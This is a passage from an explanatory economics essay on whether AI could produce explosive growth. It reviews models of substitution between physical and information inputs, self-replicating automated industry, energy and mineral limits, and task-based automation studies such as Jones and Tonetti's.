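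Worker mobility matters because it lets an industry cut its workforce when customers do not want all it could produce. OECD's *Miracle or Myth* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the same exercise, includes scenarios in which demand responds very little to price and workers cannot change industries. Each industry's output then has to grow as fast as its productivity, and prices must fall until buyers take all of it. By the share rule for a CES function, the spending ratio changes at (σ − 1)/σ times the productivity gap, instead of (σ − 1) times. With σ at 0.5, the fast industry loses share twice as quickly as it would if workers could leave, and with σ at 0.2, five times as quickly.

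### Income, new goods and free services

Households spend a smaller share of their income on food as they grow richer, a pattern known as Engel's law. The two-good model leaves out such income effects because it assumes that richer people buy more of everything in the same proportions. The Bundesbank cites Engel's law and names income effects as a main reason for the move into services. In the American industry data, leather, railways, farms, coal and textiles had the slowest growth in sales. All had robust productivity growth, but Nordhaus attributes their decline largely to income effects, substitute products and foreign competition.

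Income effects can lower the ceiling on growth even when σ is above 1. In the computer example, suppose each 1 percent rise in income raises demand for computers by half a percentage point less than demand for other things. Income growth of 2 percent a year then takes one point off the 2.5 percent annual rise in the spending ratio. Income growth of 5 percent takes off all 2.5 points, so spending shares stop changing and growth settles at 5 percent instead of 11. The half point is only an illustration, and if computers were a luxury, the income effect would make their share of spending rise faster.

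New goods distort the measured elasticities. Between 1990 and 2012, internet services became 5.4 percent cheaper a year relative to other consumption, while their share of spending rose 24.7 percent a year. Taken literally, this implies a σ of more than 5. But most households had no internet connection at the start of the period, so the figures mostly reflect people getting connected for the first time. The share cannot keep growing at that pace once nearly everyone is connected.

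Products also move between categories. Photographic equipment's share of consumer spending fell 6.1 percent a year even as its price fell, which looks like a σ below 1. But Nordhaus cites an estimate by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that the number of photographs taken worldwide rose 20-fold as cameras moved into phones. Nordhaus puts the unmeasured benefit at roughly $25 billion a year in 2015, about a tenth of what US consumers spent on phones, telecommunications and internet access. Those categories made up only 2.3 percent of consumer spending, and counting the photographs would raise their share to about 2.5 percent.

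Nordhaus also works out a limit on the measurement error from goods people do pay for. Consumers' purchases of information technology are about 2.5 percent of GDP. If official figures understated productivity growth in these products by as much as 10 percentage points a year, total growth would be understated by 0.25 points (he prints 0.025, a decimal error).

This limit does not apply to free services such as web search and social media, because consumers pay nothing for them and they therefore have no weight in measured spending. If users valued these services at 5 percent of consumption, and that value grew 10 percent a year, counting them would add about half a point to annual growth. That is much more than the 0.1-point drag that Nordhaus found in consumption, so leaving them out could change the sign of the demand-side effect. Even with them included, growth would stay below the rate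 of the fastest-improving good. People also need time to use free services, and time may limit the consumption of information much as labour can limit production.

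## Physical inputs as a limit, and whether machines can supply them

A free online service can reach millions of people for little more than the cost of servers and electricity. A house or a hot meal takes materials, energy, and people or machines to put them together. If σ is below 1, physical inputs like these limit output however cheap information becomes. But the limit is fixed only if the supply of those inputs is fixed, and machines that build and run other machines might increase that supply.

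### A physical sector and an intelligence sector

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into a physical and an intelligence sector. Intelligence tasks are those that can be done remotely. Tasks that must be done in person are physical, even those that take a lot of thought, such as surgery and classroom teaching. Each sector combines labour with capital, which is ordinary machines in the physical sector and AI, measured as effective computing power, in the intelligence sector. Workers move between the sectors until they earn the same in both. A CES function then combines the two sectors' outputs into total output.

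Kording and Marinescu treat the two sectors as complements because intelligence has to act through something physical, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. A better operator wastes less of the shovel's capacity, but even a perfect operator cannot dig faster than the machine allows. They also note that earlier information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to growth at its height in the 1990s and 2000s, and cite a survey in which generative AI saved 1.4 percent of working time across the American workforce. These small effects are only weak evidence that σ is below 1, because an input with a small share of income adds little to growth at first whatever σ is.

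Nobody has directly measured σ between physical and intelligence output. Kording and Marinescu set it at 0.6, the middle of the range of estimates for capital and labour in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles a physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The analogy is loose because, by their own definition, most factory workers do physical work. The estimate therefore mainly reflects how easily machines replace people whose work is both physical and mental.

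In their first simulations, both capital stocks are fixed and AI takes over a growing share of intelligence tasks, and output rises throughout. Displaced workers crowd into the physical sector, where each extra worker adds less because there are no extra machines. At first, cheap intelligence raises wages by more than the crowding lowers them, but later the crowding has the larger effect. Solving the model at its baseline values gives a wage that peaks about 30 percent above its starting level, when AI does roughly a third of intelligence tasks, and is only about 6 percent above that level once AI does all of them.

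This rise and fall in wages is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's weights to illustrate it. If the weight of the physical sector is 0.35 instead of 0.20, wages rise throughout. Doubling the stock of physical capital also makes the early rise steeper and the peak higher.

They then let AI capital keep growing after it has taken over every intelligence task. The table applies their equations and baseline values to that period, with output and wages both starting at 1.

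| Growth in AI capital after full automation | Output, σ = 0.6 | Wages, σ = 0.6 | Output, σ = 1.33 | Wages, σ = 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tenfold | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| Hundredfold | 2.9 | 5.9 | 52 | 19 |
| Thousandfold | 3.1 | 6.7 | 416 | 92 |
| Unlimited | 3.2 | 6.9 | No limit | No limit |

With σ at 0.6, output levels off at about three times its starting value. If AI capital doubled every six months, nearly all of that gain would arrive within five years. Wages rise more than output because workers are now part of the scarce input. With σ at 1.33, neither output nor wages has a limit, but if AI capital doubles only every two years, wages fall as full automation approaches and recover afterwards.

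All these results hold physical capital fixed. Kording and Marinescu defend this assumption on the grounds that capital input in the United States grew 3.4 percent a year from 1987 to 2024, which is almost no growth compared with AI. Robots are not closing the gap either, since the average price of an industrial robot fell only roughly 5 percent a year, from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing.

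### The same complementarity with a different forecast

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, also divide production into a physical and an informational part, but they argue from physics. Producing anything takes physical action, which needs energy, and it takes instructions that direct the action. They call whatever performs the action hardware. This includes human muscle, machines and computer chips. They call the instructions software, which includes human thought as well as computer programs and AI. In its simplest form their production function is

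output = F(human physical work + machines, human cognitive work + digital software)

The plus signs mean that people and machines can replace each other completely within hardware and within software. σ between hardware and software is below 1.

The physical argument shows that production needs some hardware and some software, but it does not by itself show that output has a ceiling. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, where σ is 1, output is also zero without hardware, yet adding software can raise output from a fixed amount of hardware without limit. There is a ceiling only if each unit of output requires some minimum amount of physical action. That is clearly true of a tonne of steel but less clearly of a dollar's worth of output, since people also pay for designs, stories and advice.

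Growiec and colleagues measured hardware and software in the United States from 1968 to 2019. They divided working hours between the two according to how manual each occupation is. They counted buildings as hardware and intellectual property as software, and divided equipment according to how manual the jobs using it are. They also assumed that technical progress improves software by 1.5 percent a year. On these assumptions, software grew 3.5 percent a year and hardware 1.8 percent. When they used West German data to allow for jobs becoming more cognitive over time, the estimates changed to 3.9 percent for software and 0.7 percent for hardware.

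Their value for σ between hardware and software is 0.83 in both versions. They chose it together with several other parameters so that the model would roughly reproduce average GDP growth, labour's share of income and the slightly higher pay for cognitive work, rather than estimating it statistically. Software's share of income is 56 percent at the model's reference point, so by the formula for the ceiling, unlimited software with fixed hardware would raise output 61-fold if σ is 0.83 but only 3.4-fold if it is 0.6.

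Growiec and colleagues do not expect hardware to stay fixed. In their main forecast, AI eventually automates all production and growth then rises about tenfold, from the 2 to 3 percent a year of recent decades to 20 to 30 percent, the rate at which they say computing power has been growing.

### Why the conclusions differ

In both models, output cannot exceed some multiple of the physical input. Kording and Marinescu hold that input fixed in their long-run simulations, so the ceiling is fixed too. For Growiec and colleagues, machines are part of the physical input, and the economy makes machines out of its own output. Once software is so plentiful that only hardware limits production, the growth rate is again the saving rate, s, times a machine's yearly output as a share of its value, a, now minus the fraction of machines that wears out each year, δ:

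g = s·a − δ

Growiec (2025), in *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth*, derives a growth rate of this form for a fully automated economy. Hardware and software are still complements, but building more machines raises the ceiling on output, and output rises with it.

More investment would not be enough to remove the physical limit on output in Kording and Marinescu's model, because the physical sector also needs human workers, and σ between those workers and machines is again 0.6. At the baseline values, unlimited physical capital would raise physical output 4.9-fold. Unlimited amounts of both kinds of capital would raise total output about 16-fold from its level at full automation of intelligence tasks. After that, the number of people available for physical work would limit output. Growiec and colleagues' model has no such limit because machines replace human muscle completely.

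Their forecast also depends on machines replacing human thought completely, which the historical data do not show. In the American data, σ between human cognitive work and digital software is only 0.36 in their main calibration. They assume that σ will rise above 1 once AI can do every cognitive task. If AI remains unable to do some essential cognitive tasks, their model gives growth much like today's or a gradual slowdown.

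The two papers largely agree on how information and physical inputs combine, but disagree on whether machines will be able to do everything people do at a reasonable price. Kording and Marinescu accept that robots could take over much physical work, and suggest that economists could then redefine the sectors as work done by humans and work done by machines. They think some work would probably still be left to humans, because complex robots are expensive and regulation could make them more so. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) develops a version of this argument in which, if even one essential physical task were infinitely costly to automate, people would keep doing it however much computing power there was.

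*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches the opposite result in a model where tasks are complements at any given moment. Growing output makes machines more productive at those tasks, and eventually machines' ability to replace people within each task matters more than the complementarity between tasks. Output then becomes infinite in finite time if the economy also accumulates capital; otherwise, growth dies out. Growiec also gets explosive growth if hardware can improve without limit, but regards such improvement as physically impossible because every machine needs a minimum amount of energy to do its work.

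Even full automation would not guarantee the tenfold acceleration. Computing power grew at 20 to 30 percent a year while it was a small part of the economy, and the rest of the economy supplied its buildings, electricity and customers. If everything has to grow together, the growth rate is s·a − δ, where s is the share of output invested, a is annual output per unit of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If people invest 25 percent of output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, the economy can grow 25 percent a year only if each machine produces 1.2 times its own value annually. In rich countries today, annual output is roughly a third of the value of capital. The case for much faster growth therefore depends on how quickly automated capital could reproduce itself and how much of its output people would reinvest.

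### How fast machines could copy themselves

In a fully automated industry, robots would mine ore, make steel and machine parts, assemble more robots, and build the factories, power plants and chip plants that the next generation needs. Let T be the time in years that the capital stock takes to produce goods equal to itself, after replacing what wears out. If the economy reinvests everything, it grows at a continuous rate of 1/T. It doubles in about 0.69·T rather than T because the first new machines start work before the last are finished. If it reinvests only a fraction s, it grows at s/T.

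Construction delays slow this down. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, one of a series of technical essays on self-reproducing industry, models the delay by supposing that output becomes working capital only after ℓ years. By then the economy has grown, so the addition is smaller relative to the whole, and the growth rate solves

g = (s/T)·e^(−g·ℓ)

The table gives the resulting doubling times.

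| Time for capital to reproduce itself (T) | All reinvested, no delay | All reinvested, one-year delay | Half reinvested, one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.9 years | 7.6 years | 14.5 years |
| 3 years | 2.1 years | 2.7 years | 4.8 years |
| 1 year | 0.7 years | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.1 years | 0.07 years | 0.4 years | 0.5 years |

An economy growing 20 percent a year, the rate Nordhaus uses to date a singularity, doubles every 3.8 years. Capital that reproduces itself in three years would exceed that rate if the economy reinvested everything, but not if it reinvested half and construction took a year. Construction delays matter most when reproduction is fast. With a one-year delay, cutting the reproduction time from one year to a tenth of a year makes growth only about three times as fast.

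Trammell and Korinek find that just copying the machines would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research. But the growth rate would keep rising only if the machines also improved.

To gauge T in practice, Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy using 2017 American production methods could double its physical output roughly every year. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, starts from US government input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. Companion tables show how much equipment and how many buildings each industry holds. These tables can be used to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand if they put everything they made into expansion. John von Neumann first worked out how to compute this rate.

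*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* does the calculation for 398 sectors. It assumes that each physical worker is replaced with robots that cost $30,000 apiece, excluding the computing that controls them. A data-centre server that costs $425,000, including its building and power supply, does the cognitive work of about 130 workers. If factories run as intensively as they would in a national emergency, output grows at a continuous rate of 0.79 a year, doubling in under 11 months. Costlier mining and energy and six-month construction delays for buildings lengthen the doubling time to 1.2 years. If people also consume part of the output, the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years, or growth of 38 percent a year.

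The cost of robots has little effect on how fast the economy could grow. A robot that works around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robot bodies cost ten times as much and robots needed ten times as much computing, the economy would double in just over two years if factories kept their current hours. This estimate ignores mining costs, delays and consumption.

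Binder attributes today's slower growth to a shortage of workers. Rich economies consume about four fifths of what they produce because additional factories would have nobody to run them. *Part 3* of the series reports that the maximum growth rate calculated from American tables has more than halved since 1947, because firms have spent decades replacing workers with machinery. If robot labour were cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment could be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of equipment. Choosing among old and new methods, and building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, might shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months.

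*The Industrial Explosion* gives a similar estimate: with full automation of cognitive labour and current physical technology, robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that doubling an automated industrial base should more than double output if a larger population of AI systems makes production more efficient. It also notes that capital accumulation explains little of modern growth, since capital earns only about a quarter of income. This does not count against growth from self-copying factories, because machines in an automated economy would earn labour's share as well.

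These estimates assume full automation, and they measure physical output such as machines, metal and electricity. Binder does not convert them into GDP, because the prices of machine-made goods would collapse. If consumers treat those goods and human services as complements, the Baumol effect would make GDP grow more slowly than physical output. Physical output could therefore double every year without meeting Nordhaus's criterion.

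Some specialised product could also be much harder to expand than the tables suggest. In the discussion of *Part 1*, one commenter argues that advanced chips could become a bottleneck to growth after a few doublings, because chip making is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital required, but admits that a broader sector could hide a bottleneck. A shortage of an input that has no substitute can limit output even if that input is a small share of costs.

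An economy built for human consumers would not reach its maximum growth rate immediately, because it has too few machine tools and robots and too many offices and shops. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

### The state of robots

Physical work is still far from automated, although robots have become more general. According to Binder, large language models now run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers after being trained on recordings of people operating machines remotely. A self-reproducing industry would need machines that can also repair equipment, lay foundations and commission a power plant.

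Binder thinks the main obstacle has been control rather than mechanics. Industrial arms surpassed human strength and precision more than half a century ago, but somebody had to program every movement. People have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, when operators used them to handle radioactive material. Amputees have farmed and welded with prostheses made of two rigid fingers and a cable. On this view, an AI able to do all remote work could also operate a robot, and cheap hardware would be good enough. The argument is plausible, but by Binder's account current AI is not close to doing all the work that people can.

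Manufacturers would also have to build the robots in large numbers. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average across all categories. Most components would not hold back faster growth, but the supply of high-precision reducers currently caps humanoid production at roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. These reducers are gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement. At the industry's average pace, humanoid output would take almost 15 years to reach that cap, though investment could speed this up, and Epoch AI expects the cap to rise.

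If each of those 500,000 humanoids worked around the clock and replaced four full-time workers, a year's production would do the work of two million people, a little over 1 percent of the American workforce. The total number of robots in the world has been growing more slowly than production. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, its last doubling took six years. The forecasts depend on AI that does not exist yet to shorten the doubling time to one year.

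### Energy, land, minerals and time

Even if robots could do every job, industry would still need energy, including energy to make energy equipment. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. For today's large solar installations this is about a year, so an economy running on them could not double in much less than eight months, even if nothing else limited its growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* calculates that switching the automated economy from fossil fuels to solar electricity would lengthen its shortest doubling time from about 7 months to about 17.

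The economy could not keep relying on oil for long, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

Better solar technology might relax the limit on how fast the economy can grow. *Part 4* describes thin panels that last one year instead of 25, because an economy that doubles every few months has little use for panels that last decades. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, such a system might generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. It might double in about 16 days once its factories and supply delays are included. The design suggests that energy need not keep doubling times above a year, but it is not a forecast. Nobody has built such a system, and it relies on a type of solar cell that is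 not yet in large-scale production.

The total amount of energy is a harder limit. By the same essay's figures, covering all the land on Earth with panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, which is 333 times the current use of about 18, or a little over eight doublings. Energy use would reach that level in about eight years if it doubled every year, and in about 32 years if it grew 20 percent a year. Nuclear fusion would not get around this limit for long, because the energy it released would end up as extra heat that the planet would have to radiate into space. Leaving aside industry in space, energy therefore rules out endless acceleration in physical production, though not a few decades of growth above Nordhaus's threshold.

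Minerals vary widely in abundance. Iron is so plentiful that mining ten times as much of it would raise the capital needed per tonne by at most 40 percent. Copper is scarcer, and the average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to about 0.5 percent today. An economy ten times as large would push it to about 0.15 percent. Below roughly 0.1 percent, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of in separate grains, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, since an aluminium cable of equal capacity is thicker but only half as heavy.

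Binder also points out that mining is only about 1 percent of output. That holds for the first few doublings, but a complement's share of output grows as it becomes scarcer and more expensive. If σ between minerals and everything else is 0.5, a tenfold rise in their relative cost would raise the 1 percent share to about 3 percent, and a hundredfold rise would raise it to about 9 percent.

Time is the other input that machines cannot supply. Robots working day and night could shorten construction, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. But concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and crops and trees have to grow. These delays barely affect slow growth but hold back very fast growth, as the table of doubling times shows.

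Nordhaus replies to objections of this kind that the physical inputs needed for a unit of output can shrink. His example is the energy used per computation. Growiec and colleagues report that it has halved about every year and a half for 60 years, which is 40 halvings, or a reduction by a factor of about a trillion. If energy use per unit of output fell like this everywhere, a fixed supply of energy would not limit growth for a very long time.

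The example does not carry over to materials, because computing started extremely far from its physical limits and heavy industry is already close to them. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. One more halving, which computing achieved every year and a half, would bring them to that minimum. Products can also use less material, as the thin solar panels illustrate, but a bridge or a bucket still has to hold a certain weight. If better processes and lighter designs together made physical goods three times as energy-efficient, they would add fewer than two doublings to the eight that sunlight on land allows.

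Nordhaus's reply works best where people never wanted the physical object itself. A photograph once took film, paper and chemicals, and now takes a tiny amount of electricity. The same could happen to other purchases, such as travel to meetings, which a good enough video link could replace. The value of output could then keep growing with little extra energy. There is much less scope for this in food, heating, housing and transport. If consumers treat those goods and information as complements, the physical goods will take up a growing share of spending as information gets cheaper, and limits on energy and materials will constrain growth more.

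## Human tasks as weak links when automation spreads

Machines can keep expanding the supply of physical inputs only if they can do the mining, building and repair work that people do now. Until they can do all of it, growth depends on how machine work combines with human work. Economists study this by dividing production into tasks. Farming, for example, requires tilling the soil and planting seed. These tasks are complements, since better tilling cannot make up for unplanted seed, but a tractor can completely replace people in the tilling.

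A task like this is a weak link if production cannot do without it, because it then limits output however well the other tasks go. The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger partly inspired an early model of this kind, which Michael Kremer published in 1993, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of the published version of Jones's essay. The shuttle exploded because cold weather had made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle, and no other part could make up for a leaking seal. Jones finds weak links in office work and research too. A computer inverts a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its risks forward, since an attack on a single link, such as the financial system, can do great damage.

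### Easy substitution within tasks, hard substitution between them

In simplified form, Jones and Tonetti write the model in two lines:

Y = Z·(Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is below 1

Yᵢ = kᵢ·Kᵢ + lᵢ·Lᵢ

The first line combines the tasks into output, and Z covers general improvements. The second gives the output of one task, where Kᵢ machines and Lᵢ workers have productivities kᵢ and lᵢ. Within the task, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever costs less per unit. A machine that costs $20 an hour and completes 10 units in that time costs $2 per unit. A worker who costs $30 an hour and completes 12 units costs $2.50 per unit, so the firm uses the machine.

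Joseph Zeira published an early model of this kind in 1998, with σ between tasks equal to 1. In his model, capital's share of income equals α, the share of tasks that machines do, and output per person grows at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of general productivity. If g is 1 percent a year, raising α from one third to two thirds would double growth from 1.5 to 3 percent a year. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) explains that this conflicts with history, because both growth and capital's share were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century even though machines kept taking over tasks.

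Aghion and colleagues resolve the conflict by setting σ between tasks below 1. Each newly automated task then raises capital's share of income, while the growing abundance of capital lowers it by making the output of automated tasks cheaper. These two effects can balance if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. In one simulation, the economy approaches full automation, yet growth settles at 2 percent a year and labour still earns about two thirds of income. But if automation is fast enough, capital's share goes to 100 percent, and if machines also improve at the tasks they already do, growth is generally not steady.

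Labour keeps its share in this simulation because automation concentrates people on fewer tasks. When machines take over half of the tasks that people still do, the same workforce can put twice as many people on each remaining task. Those are the tasks that limit output, so output rises.

The model also explains why σ between capital and labour is higher than σ between tasks. Suppose σ between tasks is 0.3, labour earns 65 percent of income, and machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers. If machines keep doing the same tasks as before, firms use 0.3 percent more capital per worker. But firms also shift some tasks from people to machines. If these tasks account for 0.2 percent of the wage bill, firms need 0.2 percent fewer workers and about 0.37 percent more capital, because the wage bill is almost twice the capital bill and a marginal task costs the same whether a person or a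 machine does it. In total, capital per worker rises by about 0.87 percent, so σ between capital and labour is about 0.87.

The σ in Nordhaus's growth model is of this broader kind, and it therefore depends on which tasks machines can take over next.

### What automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti use the model to ask how much of American productivity growth came from automation. The switch from a worker to a machine adds nothing by itself. If machines get cheaper gradually, a firm switches at the moment when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better and the worker would hardly have improved. With s as capital's share of income,

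TFP growth = baseline + s·(growth of machines' task productivity − growth of people's)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at the tasks they do, plus improvements from other sources. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline is at most −0.1 percent a year and machines' lead is at least 3.6 percentage points a year. With s at 35 percent, that lead accounts for all of the 1.2 percent annual TFP growth.

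A baseline near zero is consistent with the 2.3 percent annual growth in workers' measured productivity, after adjusting for labour's share of income, because automation raises this measure by concentrating people on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, automating 1 percent of the remaining human tasks adds about 1.4 points. Jones and Tonetti estimate that firms automated 1.7 percent of those tasks a year, which would add 2.4 points and leave no growth to attribute to people getting better at their tasks. The data are already adjusted for better education. Jones and Tonetti also doubt that a college graduate without a computer inverts matrices much faster today than one did in 1950.

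The estimate assumes that newly automated tasks use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks that stay with people. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Machines would then first take over the tasks that people do slowly, which use a lot of labour.

| Sector | TFP growth per year | Share of remaining human tasks automated per year | Machines' lead over people, points per year | TFP growth lost without further automation |
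|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 1.7% | at least 3.6 | at least 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 2.0% | at least 3.2 | at least 28% |
| Computers, 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 4.2% | at least 9.5 | at least 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 2.4% | at least 5.5 | at least 57% |
| Retail, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 1.6% | at least 8.5 | at least 50% |
| Software and publishing, 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.2% | at least 3.8 | at least 50% |

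The last column reports a thought experiment in which machines keep improving but take over no new tasks after the first year. In private business, this removes 87 percent of TFP growth since 1950. Machines become extremely good at the tasks they did in 1950, so by the share rule capital's share of income falls almost to zero instead of reaching 42 percent, and further improvements hardly matter. The experiment assumes machines would have improved just as fast, although Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would probably have shifted.

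The weakest part of this work is the measurement of automation. No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches and summarises sources with a language model. For each sector, it listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950, and estimated what fraction of each task machines did in each decade. On average, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The published instructions for the motor industry still refer to "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task, apparently left over from the agriculture version.

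If the true rate of automation was half the language model's estimate, the minimum lead of machine productivity growth over human productivity growth in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. So the finding that machines' productivity outgrew people's by at least 3 points a year in every sector depends almost entirely on the model's answers. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times, which will show how consistent the answers are, but checking whether they are right would require independent records of what machines did.

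The growth lost without further automation also depends on σ. It is 57 percent when σ is 0.1 and 134 percent when σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity had fallen. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, reports different, earlier estimates, with machines' lead at 5 points and automation's contribution to growth at around half.

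### Three long-run outcomes at two speeds

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research, which produces ideas. Ideas make machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better, so machines take over more tasks, output rises, and research spending rises with it. But ideas also get harder to find, which weakens this feedback. When the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research.

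The long-run outcome depends on the last few tasks, and Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities. The σ column follows from how capital's share behaves in each case.

| Tasks that people do in the long run | Capital's share of income | σ between capital and labour | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent, permanently | Falls to zero | 0.3 | Slows to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year |
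| A fraction that shrinks towards zero | Stays near 36% | 1 | Depends on the strength of the feedback |
| None | Rises to 100% | Infinite | Explodes |

The three paths thus correspond to Nordhaus's cases of σ below 1, equal to 1 and above 1, although σ between tasks is 0.3 in all three. We cannot tell from data on past automation which case applies, because the paths look the same until few human tasks are left.

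Jones and Tonetti run each case with two rates of machine improvement. The first continues the historical trend in the private business sector, where machines' productivity has grown 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. The second assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. These figures are from the March 2026 version of the paper.

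| | All machines improve as in private business | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some tasks stay human |

The slow scenario probably reaches 2.5 percent before the date given in the paper's text, because it could not otherwise produce a 13 percent gain by 2060. The fast scenario starts in 2020 with growth at more than twice its actual long-run rate, so it is best to read its dates as the number of years after such a change begins.

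Φ measures the strength of the feedback when the human fraction shrinks towards zero. It is the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when total output, and with it research spending, is 1 percent higher. If Φ is below 1, each round of feedback is weaker than the last, and growth settles at n·Φ/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, each round is stronger than the last, and growth explodes in finite time.

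In the slow scenario, Φ is 0.95. With population growing 1 percent a year, growth would reach 19 percent, just short of Nordhaus's threshold, but only after a very long time. This result is sensitive to Φ, since a value of 0.90 would give 9 percent and 0.80 would give 4 percent. In the fast scenario, Φ is about 2, so income explodes even though people always do some shrinking fraction of the tasks. Weak links delay the explosion to about 40 years in the full model, compared with 23 years in a simple equation with the same Φ and starting growth rate.

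Even if some tasks always require people, output could grow a lot before those tasks limit it. At the model's values for 2023, people do 19 percent of tasks and earn 58 percent of income. If machines took over all but 3 percent of tasks and could do unlimited amounts of that work, and everybody moved into the remaining tasks, the equations imply that output would rise about 18-fold, equivalent to 145 years of growth at 2 percent a year. This estimate is probably too high because it assumes that displaced people would be as good at the remaining tasks as those who already do them.

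The projections have changed between versions. In an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti, output was 4 percent above trend by 2040 and 19 percent above by 2060. In slides from May 2026, Jones calls the fast scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere", and growth in it reaches 13 percent by 2040 instead of 9.6 percent. The slow scenario hardly changed, with income 15 percent above trend in 2060.

### Whether every task is essential

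Jones and Tonetti set σ between tasks at 0.3 because most estimates of σ between capital and labour are below 1, and σ between tasks should be lower still. But that does not justify using the same value for every task, however much the economy changes. With σ at 0.3, production would stop if any task, however minor, were missing.

*Comment on Barnett 2025* argues that a CES function fitted to small past changes was never meant to handle a thousandfold increase in the remote workforce. Remote workers may replace others easily at first and then run out of work they can take over, so a high σ can fall quickly and leave bottlenecks. The function could also understate how easily inputs can be substituted. A task may look essential while it is cheap because nobody has had a reason to find a way to do without it.

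In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) replaces the single σ with a distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow forever only if the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while both stay bounded. Restrepo suggests that bottlenecks may include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, while supplementary work may include crafts, literature and hospitality. Bottlenecks are a broader category than weak links, because in a CES economy with any finite σ, even one above 1, every task is a bottleneck: if the amount of a task is fixed, the value of an extra unit grows without limit as output does.

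Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without limit and that a finite amount of it can do any job, controlling machines when the work is physical. It follows that machines eventually take over all bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, an extra unit would become more valuable as the rest of the economy grew, until it was worth more than the computing power needed to do the same work. People may go on doing supplementary work, but that doesn't hold back growth, and output then grows as fast as computing power. If computing also does the research, output grows faster still, but it doesn't become infinite in finite time, because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given.

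By this reasoning, a low σ between tasks is a reason to automate, because scarcity raises the reward for replacing the people in a weak link. Jones and Tonetti's model works the same way if machines can do every task at a finite cost. The disagreement is over whether machines can do every essential task at a finite cost, and how long automating them would take. Restrepo gives no dates, but his figures allow a rough estimate. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, based on an estimate for early 2023, and a human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then be 8,000 to 8 million times as powerful as all computers. If computing capacity doubled every year from 2023, it would match them between about 2036 and 2046. This assumes that replacing a worker takes as much computing power as a brain has, but AI might need far less or far more.

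### How fast machines will take over the remaining tasks

The slow scenario assumes that automation responds to new ideas as it has since 1950. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that a model fitted to more than 40 years of data does not reflect developments in the last three to five. AI might let scientists combine earlier work more easily and choose better experiments, which would change the parameters that Jones and Tonetti hold fixed.

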